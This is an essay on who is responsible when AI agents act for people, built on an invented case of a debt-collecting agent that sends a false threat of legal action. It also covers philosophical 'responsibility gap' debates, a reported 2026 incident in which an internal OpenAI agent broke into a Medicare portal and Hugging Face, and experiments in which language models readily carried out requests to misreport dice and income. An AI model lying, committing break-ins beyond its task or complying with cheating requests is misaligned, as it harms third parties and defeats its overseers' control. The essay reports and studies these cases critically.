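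The letter might still count as the firm's. Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez both draw on a theory that things, as well as people, can have a status because we accept that they do, as a piece of paper counts as a dollar bill. We also accept an email from a firm's account as the firm's word. For example, a shop's automatic receipt counts as the shop's confirmation that it has the customer's money, and nobody asks which employee sent it. On this extension of the theory, the firm did tell the debtor that it had hired a lawyer, because the letter came from its account, whoever or whatever composed it. This doesn't make Ana a liar, but she can't treat the letter as something that merely happened to her, and she will have to withdraw it if she wants to disown it.

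Garcia-Godinez also holds that nobody can authorise a crime. If I order Brian to kill Scott, I have not killed Scott by proxy, because I had no right to kill him that I could pass on to Brian. Likewise, even if Ana had ordered a criminal threat, she would not have made it by proxy. She would still seem responsible for it, but proxy agency is the wrong test for that case. The doctrines of innocent agency and complicity cover people who get others to do what no one may do.

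### Did Ana threaten the debtor?

In the original story, Ana frightened the debtor without meaning to, and her firm sent him a threat, but she neither threatened him nor had him threatened. This answer comes from applying the tests to a case that none of their authors considered, and small changes to the story would change it.

| What Ana did | With the AI agent | With the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Said "recover the money" and never saw the letter | She frightened the debtor but did not threaten him | The clerk threatened him and lied |
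| Said "scare him if you have to" | She threatened him; whether she also lied is unclear | She had him threatened; the lie is the clerk's |
| Said "tell him we've hired a lawyer", and the clerk knows it is false | She threatened him and lied | The clerk lied on her orders; she had him threatened |
| Put a false note about a lawyer in the file | She lied to him | She lied to him through an innocent clerk |
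| Read the draft and approved it | She threatened him and lied | Both of them did |
| Approved the draft without reading it | She sent a threat but did not lie | The clerk lied; she sent it carelessly |

"She had him threatened" appears only in the clerk's column. We say that someone had a thing done when another person did it and could have refused. If the AI agent is not such a person, a threat that Ana orders is her own, just as a man who fires a gun shoots his victim himself rather than having him shot. Someone who gives an order to a human subordinate shares authorship of the resulting act with the subordinate, but someone who gives the same order to an AI agent is the act's only author.

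The more specific Ana's instruction is, the more of the letter is hers. "Scare him if you have to" makes her the author of a threat, although not obviously of this one. She left the means open, so many different letters would have fit the instruction, and a person who asks for a frightening letter can't be very surprised to get a false one. But she might have wanted the agent to frighten him with the truth, for instance by mentioning interest charges.

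Approval matters because it gives her a choice of her own after the agent has made its selection. She knows there is no lawyer, so if she reads the draft and sends it, she lies, whether the idea came from the software or from a novel. If she presses the approval button forty times a day without looking, she is still the sender of whatever was on the screen, but she can't intend a lie she hasn't read. She also makes a choice of her own if the debtor later rings and she says, "Yes, pay by Friday or we'll see you in court", because she is now threatening him in her own words.

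Cases where the user foresees what the agent might do are harder to judge. Suppose the agent invented a lawyer last month, and Ana uses it again. If she is counting on it to bluff, she intends the threat, and it is hers as much as if she had typed it. If she knows that it might bluff but hopes that it won't, she still hasn't threatened anyone, although she is much harder to excuse. Krook uses a different test when a criminal user's AI agent commits a further crime, and asks whether the user foresaw that crime as possible. English law once applied this test to human accomplices, but the UK Supreme Court rejected it in *R v Jogee* (2016) and held that foresight is only evidence of intention.

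In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) argues that a harm involving AI can be traceable to people who did not cause it intentionally. In one of her examples, a care home uses a robot to help residents out of their chairs. One resident tells it what he wants in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot pulls too hard, injuring his shoulders and wrists in a way nobody foresaw. Porter argues that the harm is still attributable to the people who decided to delegate the lifting, both those at the care home and those who designed and approved the robot. This holds even though they had given up control of what the robot did next, but whether they are to blame is a separate question.

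Her argument explains why Ana can't shrug off the letter, but it is about the harm, not about whose act it was. The care home's manager did not wrench Tom's shoulders, though he may well be the person Tom should talk to about it. Similarly, the debtor's fright may be attributable to Ana even though the lie was not hers.

### AI agents that act through people

The cases so far involve a person acting through a machine, but Krook considers an AI agent that acts through people. If its user gives it a credit card and an account on a freelancing site, the agent can hire someone, send them instructions and pay them. RentAHuman is a site that exists for this purpose. A listing from February 2026 was for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

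The person with the Pepsi knew what he would be doing and could see it was harmless. Krook worries about jobs that only look harmless because each worker sees one piece of the plan. In his main example, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people online to register a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. The user comes back weeks later and is horrified.

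Krook concludes that a crime has occurred for which nobody is responsible. The workers are innocent agents if they did not know what they were part of. The AI agent can't have a guilty mind in law. The developer did not foresee the scheme, and the user did not intend it.

The example shows that innocent agency assumes somebody further up the chain knew what was going on, as Saunders knew about the poison. The doctrine relies on this assumption when it attributes an unwitting worker's act to whoever was using him. In Krook's example, only a piece of software further up the chain has the whole plan, and the user above it had a different plan.

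But the conclusion is too strong. If a crime requires intention and nobody had any, no crime has occurred, only a harm that would have been a crime if someone had intended it. Other offences require only recklessness, or no guilty mind at all, and a user who gave a system money and an open-ended order to get more might be guilty of one of those. Krook proposes making more use of such offences.

The workers are not always innocent. Krook points out that a worker who suspects something and takes care not to ask may count as having a guilty mind. A worker who understands the plan and goes ahead is the author of what he does, and he cannot defend himself by saying that his instructions came from something that can't be prosecuted. Hart and Honoré's test gives the same result, because the act is not traced back past his free and informed choice, even if a machine prompted it. Krook describes the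 case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he planned to assassinate the Queen and got the reply, "That's very wise." He was later arrested on royal grounds with a crossbow. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted, but the court still convicted and sentenced Chail for what he did.

Ana's agent could also use people, for example by hiring a courier to hand the debtor a sealed letter containing the threat. The courier doesn't know what he is carrying, so he threatens nobody, and neither does Ana as long as she knows nothing about it. But the letter and the agent's instructions to the courier will usually be on record for her to read. If she reads them and lets the delivery go ahead, the threat is hers.

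## Who is responsible when a surrogate machine does wrong?

Ana's debtor received a false threat that Ana did not make, and the AI agent that wrote it probably cannot deserve blame. The debtor may therefore seem to have a serious complaint and nobody to direct it at. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether such cases occur and, if so, what to do about them.

### The responsibility-gap argument

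The term "responsibility gap" comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. When a machine did harm, he wrote, people traditionally held its operator or manufacturer responsible, or nobody if they could find no personal fault. He thought this practice broke down for machines that learn, because they can change their own rules while running. In such cases, Matthias says in a passage quoted by Gunkel, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He imagined one that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argued that we could not fairly blame its programmer or the commanding officer, and could not sensibly hold the weapon itself responsible. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

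Köhler gives a general version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. When a machine acts on its own and does serious harm, it seems that somebody ought to be responsible.
2. Only a moral agent can be responsible, and the machine is not one.
3. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it and could foresee it.
4. The machine's independence takes away people's control over the outcome, or their ability to foresee it.
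5. So nobody is responsible, although it seems that somebody ought to be.

The claim about lost control and foresight is the most doubtful, because both come in degrees. Ana had some of each, since she had let the agent send letters she hadn't read and might have guessed that it would sometimes go too far. The argument is missing a standard for how much control and foresight is enough to make someone responsible.

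Matthias's reason for the claim also doesn't quite fit today's AI agents. The language model inside Ana's agent does not normally change while she uses it, so its developer can test the same model on thousands of imaginary debtors before selling it. The developer won't foresee every letter the agent will write, but should get a fair idea of how often it bluffs.

### Blaming the machine

One way to avoid the conclusion is to argue that machines can be responsible. Gunkel discusses proposals of this kind under the heading "machine ethics". Wendell Wallach, for example, says that a machine need only be "functionally moral", meaning it can make ethical decisions even if it has little or no understanding of what it is doing. Gunkel finds a precedent in companies, which the law treats as persons because this is useful, not because anyone thinks they are conscious.

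The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave a reason for doubt when he described the bureaucrat who says "I just follow the rules". Such a person is committed to applying a procedure and no longer feels responsible for getting a good result. Mark Coeckelbergh went further and compared rule-following robots to psychopaths, because they could behave correctly without compassion or care.

A rule against inventing lawyers would still have helped the debtor. But if the rule fails, blaming the agent achieves very little because, unlike a company, it has no money and no members who could do better next time. Any improvement has to come from Ana or the developer.

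### Acting together under supervision

Most other answers are attempts to identify the people responsible. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose view Köhler discusses in detail, denies that a machine's independence frees people from responsibility for the harm it does. He says that present AI systems have "supervised agency", meaning that they pursue goals in a rule-governed way while some authority supervises them and can stop them or take over. He argues that such a system acts together with its supervisor, so we should decide who is responsible as we do when several people act together.

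Nyholm's example is a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work. The adult, whose idea it was, watches and would start giving orders if necessary. The adult is responsible for the robbery even though he does very little. Nyholm thinks the same is true of someone who supervises a self-driving car from inside it, and of a company that monitors its cars and updates them to drive the way it prefers.

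Köhler agrees about who is responsible in these cases but denies that the people and the machines are acting together. Two people are going for a walk together, rather than just happening to walk side by side, only if each intends that they go for a walk. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, which Köhler considers Nyholm's best hope, each must also intend this partly because of the other's intention, in a way that fits both their plans, and each must know all this about the other. A self-driving car can take its passenger home without any such intention. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if it intends anything, intends to drive to an address. Adding a chain of command doesn't make this a joint action, because a subordinate who acts together with a superior must still intend the joint activity.

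A more practical problem for Nyholm's account is that Ana was not supervising the agent. She could have stopped it, but she was busy with other work. Nyholm could answer that a person who ought to supervise and doesn't is at fault. This seems right, but then Ana is responsible because of her neglect, and we no longer need the idea that she and the agent acted together.

### AI agents and attack dogs

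Köhler's simpler explanation is that people are responsible for how they use instruments, and that an instrument can be a minimal agent. People ride horses, search for drugs with dogs and keep cats to catch mice. These animals have goals and act on them, but if a police dog bites a bystander, nobody thinks the dog's agency frees the humans of all responsibility.

When a trained dog hurts somebody, we ask whether the people involved took proper care. The trainer should have trained the dog well enough for the job, made sure a handler could control it and told the buyer about the risks. The handler should have known these risks, used the dog only for work it was trained to do and kept it away from bystanders. If either of them failed to do this, that person is responsible. Köhler says similar rules apply to the developers and users of AI, and should be stricter, because people have more control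 over an AI system's behavior than over a dog's.

He also argues that it makes no difference whether the instrument is an agent. Suppose a job could be done with either a dog or a partly random machine, and each has a five per cent chance of hurting a bystander. Someone who chooses the dog is exactly as responsible for the risk as someone who chooses the machine.

The obvious objection is that nobody can foresee what an AI system will do. Köhler replies that this could mean two things. The first is that the system's behaviour is impossible to predict at all. A chess program like that is harmless, but an officer who sends an armed robot into battle, knowing that nobody can tell what it will do, is reckless, and his ignorance is the reason to blame him. The second is that the system is reliable but nobody can completely rule out harm, as with a well-trained dog. Responsibility then depends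 on how likely and how serious the harm was, and on whether everyone took due care. If they did and the risk was small, Köhler says, the harm was an accident. Nobody is responsible for it, but there is no responsibility gap, because there is no reason to think that anybody ought to be.

This is the most convincing answer so far, because it explains why Ana's ignorance doesn't automatically excuse her. She gave a system access to her customers without finding out how it behaved. If she had tested it on old invoices and found nothing wrong, she would have a much better excuse.

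However, the faults Köhler's account lets us blame people for can be much less serious than what happened. The debtor could accuse the clerk of lying, but he can accuse Ana only of carelessness. The difference is much greater in Sparrow's example, where a pilot who bombed the surrendering soldiers would be a war criminal, but the officer who sent the weapon may be guilty only of trusting an inadequate test. John Danaher calls a related problem the "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a terrible harm and nobody is a suitable target. Köhler could fairly reply that wanting a culprit doesn't mean there is one. After a flood, too, people often look for someone guilty of a serious wrong, and sometimes find only an official who delayed repairing a wall.

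The other difficulty is that people have had only a few years to learn what careful treatment of an AI agent involves, compared with thousands of years for dogs. Köhler himself says that working out the detailed rules will take more research. Until then, a developer and a customer can each sincerely believe that checking the letters was the other's job.

### The decision to delegate

Porter, who used the example of the care-home robot, looks at the earlier decision to delegate. People who delegate a task to a machine give up control of what it does next, but they choose to do so.

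This exposes a weakness in Matthias's argument, which focuses on who has control while the machine is acting. A drunk driver may have no real control over his car when it hits somebody, but we don't excuse him, because he had control when he decided to drive. Ana likewise had full control when she decided to let the agent send letters she hadn't read.

But the drunk driver also knew that drinking makes crashes more likely. If he had reasonably believed he was drinking fruit juice, we would not blame him, although he chose to drink it and to drive. So an earlier decision supports blame only if the person could have foreseen roughly the kind of harm that followed. Porter avoids this objection because she treats blame as a separate question. But then the debtor may still find that nobody deserves his blame, which was the original worry.

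### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame and argue that people should take responsibility anyway. Trystan Goetze says that the people who build a computer system are "morally entangled" with what it does, and should take responsibility for the harm it causes even when they are not at fault.

We already expect something like this in ordinary life. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to persuade him that he isn't to blame, but they would think it strange if he felt no worse about it than they did. Parents likewise apologise and pay for the glass when their son breaks a neighbour's window, even if they were looking after him sensibly.

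Ana can do much the same. She can ring the debtor, withdraw the threat, apologise and stop the agent from sending anything she hasn't read. She didn't lie, so none of this requires her to admit to lying.

Ana has a duty to deal with the letter whether or not she was careless, because she runs the firm, benefits from the agent's work and is the only person who can withdraw the letter. Someone might object that if taking responsibility is optional, Ana can decline, and the debtor is no better off, while if it is a duty, she was responsible all along and has nothing to "take". The second half of this objection is mistaken, because a duty to put things right doesn't have to come from having done wrong.

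A more serious worry is that taking responsibility can be an empty gesture. A company can announce that it takes full responsibility, hoping people will stop asking whether it did anything wrong. The parents' apology is admirable if they were watching their son, but if they had left him alone with a box of stones, the neighbour would be right to point that out.

### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher has also questioned whether responsibility gaps are always bad. Some decisions are tragic, in the sense that every option seriously wrongs somebody, and whoever decides has to live with that. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator faces such a decision. If a machine made the choice, no doctor would have to carry the guilt of letting a patient die. Danaher thinks that relieving people of such burdens can be a good reason to delegate a decision to a machine, even if nobody is then fully responsible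 for it.

The gap might not exist in this case. Somebody has to decide whether the machine should favour younger patients or those who arrived first, so part of the tragic choice would pass to the people who approve its rules. That could still be an improvement, because they would have time to think and wouldn't have the patients in front of them. But while the doctor would be relieved of the choice, the family of the patient who dies could no longer ask the person who made the decision why she made it.

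Even if the argument works for ventilators, it doesn't apply to Ana. She had no tragic choice to make, because an honest reminder would have wronged nobody. The agent saved her an hour's work and an awkward phone call. Her convenience would be the only reason to also relieve her of all responsibility for what it wrote.

### Many hands and the nearest human

The argument for a gap is that no one person has enough control to be held responsible. Gunkel surveys, without endorsing, an alternative he calls "hybrid responsibility", which spreads responsibility over a network of people and machines. Its supporters point to cases in which many people each contribute a little. An investigation of 100 shipping accidents, for instance, found that they usually resulted from complicated coincidences that the people involved could rarely have foreseen. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues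 give climate change as another example.

The trouble with dividing responsibility between people and a machine, as Gunkel says, is that somebody still has to decide which part is the machine's. Nobody can answer for that part, so the division would narrow the responsibility gap without closing it. It would be better to divide responsibility only among the people.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns about the opposite mistake, putting all the blame on one person who doesn't deserve it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. This is usually the person closest to the accident, such as an operator who gets control back from an automatic system a few seconds before a crash.

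The human supervisors Nyholm describes are obvious candidates for unfair blame. If a company pays someone to watch a self-driving car that hardly ever needs her help, she will eventually stop paying attention, and the company could have predicted that. She may have been "in charge" on paper, but we should also ask whether she had the time, information and power to prevent the accident. The same goes for a clerk who has to approve 400 letters a day from an AI agent. Blaming him is no fairer than scapegoating the computer, and probably does more harm, since he can lose his job.

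Ana could be a crumple zone too. Suppose the developer advertised its agent as something customers could switch on and forget, and mentioned only in the small print that they should check every letter. Ana would still be partly responsible for the letter, but the developer would have no right to put all the blame on her.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released by the Australian government, the agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. As in Ana's case, the agent did wrong in how it pursued a harmless goal.

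The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that other OpenAI agents broke into the American technology company Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI found the Australian breach in August while reviewing its records in response. OpenAI waited about four weeks, then on 10 September emailed a public address for reporting security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

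There may be a responsibility gap for the break-in, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it, but there can't be one for the four-week delay in August and September, because by then people at the company knew what had happened and chose when to tell the Australians.

Even the break-in is a simpler case than Ana's letter in one respect. OpenAI built the agent, chose its safeguards and set it to work, so OpenAI was both developer and user, and there was no customer with whom it could trade blame.

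Nyholm's account doesn't fit the break-in well, because the supervisor took almost two months to notice it and so was hardly supervising. In October the company told a parliamentary hearing that it now monitored models in real time during tests, and that this had enabled it to alert the state government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Closer supervision was therefore possible by the autumn. It was probably possible in June as well, though improving its precautions doesn't prove that the company's earlier ones were negligent.

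Köhler's comparison with animals is more useful here. A trainer may have good reasons to test a dog without a muzzle, but he should do it in a closed yard. OpenAI may likewise have had good reasons to test an agent without the usual safeguards, but it then had a stronger duty to make sure the agent couldn't get into other people's computers. Porter would also attribute the break-in to the people who decided to run the agent under those conditions. How much they are to blame depends on what they knew about the risk in June, before the attack on Hugging Face made it obvious.

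### Who answered, and for what

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear at the hearing on 6 October, after the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Kwon began by apologising, saying that the breach "should not have happened" and that the company's response was "not good enough".

He said more about the delay than about the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anybody. He also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had wanted to contact technical people, but he did not offer this as an excuse. He said that AI agents can be "used in an accidental way", and that this was what had happened in the break-in. The phrase is misleading, because OpenAI used the agent on purpose and only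 the break-in was unintended. People wanted to know whether the company had taken proper care, and on Köhler's view, calling the break-in an accident is justified only if it had.

Kwon was answerable in the ordinary sense, since he faced questions, gave explanations and admitted they weren't good enough. He also did something like what Goetze recommends when he apologised on behalf of the company that ran the agent, though nobody suggested he had run it himself. The apology came with some costly changes. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day checking its records for similar incidents, and it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world about breaches.

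Kwon also agreed that the break-in might have remained undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. The company deserves some credit for reporting it, but the Australians could call it to account only because it had chosen to tell them. Even when it is clear who is responsible for a harm, they may never answer for it if nobody knows the harm occurred.

The hearing also shows how easily responsibility spreads over a network. Kwon sensibly advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. Services Australia did have a weakness to repair, but that doesn't excuse the break-in. The agency's cybersecurity staff could easily have become a moral crumple zone because they left the email unread for a day and a half, but they had nothing to do with the break-in, which had happened almost three months earlier.

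### What has followed

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and to introduce a bill in 2027. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. But the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). For now, companies can decide whether to report.

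Another recommendation is a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The proposal is close to Köhler's account because a court would only have to decide whether the company had been careful enough, not whether the model or anyone at the company had intended the harm. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison to a loaded gun suits a company that has tested its agents and seen them break into things, but it is less fair to someone like Ana, who has been told that the AI is a harmless office tool.

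Nobody had faced charges over the Medicare breach by then. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun investigating because they had received no formal report of a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, but he described the direct effects of the breach as minor.

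HeadTopics also reports that companies are likely to get some protection from penalties if they report incidents promptly. Although this could let a careless company off lightly, investigators can't find out whether a company was careless until somebody tells them about the incident. The Medicare breach went unnoticed in Australia for almost three months.

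## Do people behave and blame differently when a machine acts for them?

Some arguments about AI agents depend on guesses about human behaviour. Helen Nissenbaum feared that people would use the computer as an excuse, and Johnson and Noorman expected people to build better machines if they knew they would have to answer for them. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people act worse when someone or something else acts for them, and whether others then excuse them. Most of these tests used games played for small sums of money.

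### Delegating to another person

People already use other people to get selfish results without making the selfish choice themselves. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments with a version of the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides some money and another, the recipient, has to accept the division. Over several rounds, the dictators either divided the money themselves or hired agents to do it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases almost nothing. The dictators tended to hire the agents who gave least away.

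Delegation does not always lead to more selfish decisions. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let people choose between dividing money themselves and passing the decision to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. This makes sense if some selfish people are happy to be selfish in person. Comparisons between delegators and non-delegators may therefore partly reflect who chose to delegate.

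Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied whether delegating a decision also protects the delegator from blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to share. One player, the dictator, could choose an equal split of 5 points each, or an unequal one that gave 9 points each to the dictator and a second player and 1 point each to the other two. The dictator could also leave the choice to the second player, who could not refuse. One of the remaining two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others. Bartling and Fischbacher used these deductions to measure whom that player held responsible.

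In a separate version, the dictator could leave the choice to a die instead of a person. Everyone knew the roll had a 40 per cent chance of producing the unequal split.

| Who chose the unequal split | Average points taken from the dictator | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
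| The die, after the dictator delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A dictator who left the unfair choice to the second player lost less than a third as many points as one who made it himself. Dictators seem to have expected this. Only 17 per cent delegated when nobody could take points away, but 56 per cent did when somebody could. Delegating was also the most profitable option, and when other students played the game ten times, they delegated more often in the later rounds.

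Leaving the choice to a die protected dictators less. In that version, dictators who chose the unequal split themselves lost 4.64 points, and using the die reduced this punishment by about a third. Even that reduction is surprising, since nobody can seriously think a die is at fault.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain most of the pattern with a simple measure of responsibility. Before anyone moves, an observer has an estimate of how likely the unequal split is, and this probability rises to 100 per cent if the split is chosen. Each player is responsible for the share of the rise that his move caused. Suppose the observer starts at 30 per cent and thinks that second players choose the unequal split 40 per cent of the time. The dictator raises the probability from 30 to 40 per cent by delegating, and the second player raises it from 40 to 100 by choosing the unequal split. The dictator then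 has 10/70, or one seventh, of the responsibility, and the second player has six sevenths.

This measure predicted the deductions better than measures based on the outcome or on the players' intentions. But it assigns no responsibility to chance, so a dictator who made the unequal split more likely by using a die counts as fully responsible for a bad result. Players were more lenient toward such dictators than the measure predicted.

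An AI agent selects an option, as the second player does, but like the die it has no points to lose. If people treat it like the second player, Ana can avoid most of the blame for a nasty letter by letting the agent write it. She will avoid much less if they treat it like the die.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people ask machines to do things they would not do themselves. They used the die-roll task, a standard way to measure cheating. A participant sees a die roll, reports a number and earns that many cents, even if the number is higher than the one she saw. In this version, everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

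In the first study, 597 people in the United States reported their rolls in one of four ways, which the researchers assigned at random.

| How the participant reported | What she did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Entered each number herself | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told a machine what to report for each number from 1 to 6 | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of reports to train the machine on: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
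| A broad goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was very similar to that in the first study. In the first study, the odds of cheating were about 13 times higher with examples and goals than with rules and personal reports. In the second, they were about 20 times higher.

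Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people don't like to see themselves as dishonest. Writing the rule "if it's a 1, report a 6" means writing down the lie, but turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the false report to the machine and avoid thinking about the details.

This is probably right but incomplete, because it can't explain why honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent when people used explicit rules, which leave nothing vague. The researchers had not expected that drop. Perhaps people find it easier to lie once, when setting up a rule, than to enter one false number after another.

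The 15 per cent figure may make the fall in honesty look steeper than it was, because only the dial's extreme setting for accuracy counted as honest. A person who moved it by one notch counted as a partial cheat. Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they measured how far the reported numbers were inflated, so the effect isn't just a result of the scoring. Participants could also gain at most 25 cents by cheating. It is hard to say how the percentages would change with larger sums, which would tempt people more but also give them more reason to worry about getting caught.

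The machines in these two studies were simple programs. With the dial, for example, the program picked numbers at random from the list of rolls and changed them until the total matched a target. So the results are about what people ask for when they can ask vaguely, not about how an AI agent interprets a vague request.

Ana's instruction to recover the money was similarly vague. But in the die-roll task, the only way to earn more was to lie, so anyone who set the dial to maximum profit was asking for lies, whereas there are many honest ways to collect a debt. The experiment suggests that some business owners will use a vague instruction to get a dishonest result they would rather not order. It doesn't measure how often an AI agent will lie for someone like Ana, who would have been happy for it to tell the truth.

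### Will the delegate obey?

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task in their own words, one set for a human and one for a chatbot. Another 975 people acted as the human agents. The machine agents were the language models GPT-4 and, later, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

There was no clear evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more than they asked the human. The people who wrote the instructions described about a quarter of them as dishonest, close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial.

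*Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview with the research team, compares the dial to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way, and says that this kind of freedom raised cheating from about 25 per cent to over 85. But the higher figure comes from people who turned a dial, whereas most users of AI agents write sentences. On the other hand, the participants had just watched videos of agents carrying out honest and dishonest instructions, which may have made it harder for them to pretend that they didn't know what a hint would lead to.

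Machine agents carried out requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. Nearly all agents of both kinds reported honestly when told to. When the principal wanted a six reported every time, Llama 3.3 complied in 79 per cent of cases and each of the other models in 98 per cent. Across this study and a later one about taxes, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though they earned more for complying.

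The researchers also gave the machines the instructions written for humans, and gave the humans the instructions written for machines, without telling them about the swap. The machines still followed the instructions and many of the humans still refused, so the wording did not cause the difference.

Of the 390 principals, 55 asked the machine to cheat fully, or about 14 in every 100. Nearly all of those 14 would get their false reports if they used one of the three models that complied most often. If they used human agents who behaved like those in the studies, only about four to six of every 14 would.

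The tax study came closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with 35 per cent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. The results, from 695 principals and 869 human agents, were similar to those of the die-roll task. The language models complied with about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, a lower rate than in the die-roll task but still higher than that of the human agents. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models are more careful about taxes because the rules are so well known.

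This time people asked the machine to declare slightly less of their income than the human, on average 82.9 per cent compared with 85 per cent. Independent raters who read the instructions didn't notice any difference.

Real employees would probably obey more often than these human agents, who were strangers doing a few minutes' work online and had no job to lose by refusing. The language models were also several generations old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

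Köbis and colleagues tried to make the models more honest by adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll task. A flat prohibition at the end of the user's message, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", worked best. Such prohibitions are hard to rely on in practice, because somebody has to think of each kind of cheating in advance, and a user who wants to cheat won't add the warning. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded well to every warning, so newer models were not necessarily easier to restrain.

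People can also get dishonest results without giving instructions. In another experiment, principals chose an agent after seeing how each one had reported die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, much as Hamman and colleagues' dictators preferred stingy ones, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest agent if it was a machine. Companies that sell debt-collecting software by its recovery rate might attract customers in the same way.

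### Does it depend on the task?

Delegating to a machine can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, published in 2022, reports this effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a likely loss for everyone. Someone who sets up an agent for such a game has to decide in advance how much she is willing to contribute, which may make her think more about the group, whereas thinking ahead in the die-roll task only helps a person cheat.

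The same paper describes research on people who interact with machines without delegating to them. A review of more than 90 experiments found that people tend to be more selfish when computer players are present, and another study found that people cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine as with a person. These results suggest that some of the dishonesty when people delegate to machines may come from the absence of human interaction rather than from delegating.

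Advice from a machine can also affect honesty. In an experiment by Leib and colleagues, advice that encouraged lying raised dishonesty by about 15 per cent, while advice that encouraged honesty had no significant effect. It made no difference whether participants knew that the advice came from an AI. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results from the original data, which makes a calculation error less likely but does not show that the effect would occur in new participants.

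More honest AI agents may not solve the problem, though Köbis and colleagues' results might suggest they would. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people choose AI agents to deal with others on their behalf. Agents that behave morally can increase cooperation at first, but over time they can make cooperative people less common, so that fewer people want such agents. It is unknown whether this would happen outside the model.

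### Who gets the blame?

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

If people thought of the machine as a die, we would expect a different result, because Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators lost more points when they left the choice to a die than when they left it to a person. The tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other. Letting a die decide what other people earn may look frivolous, while giving a job to a machine can look sensible. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the second player also profited from the unequal split, which made him an obvious person to punish.

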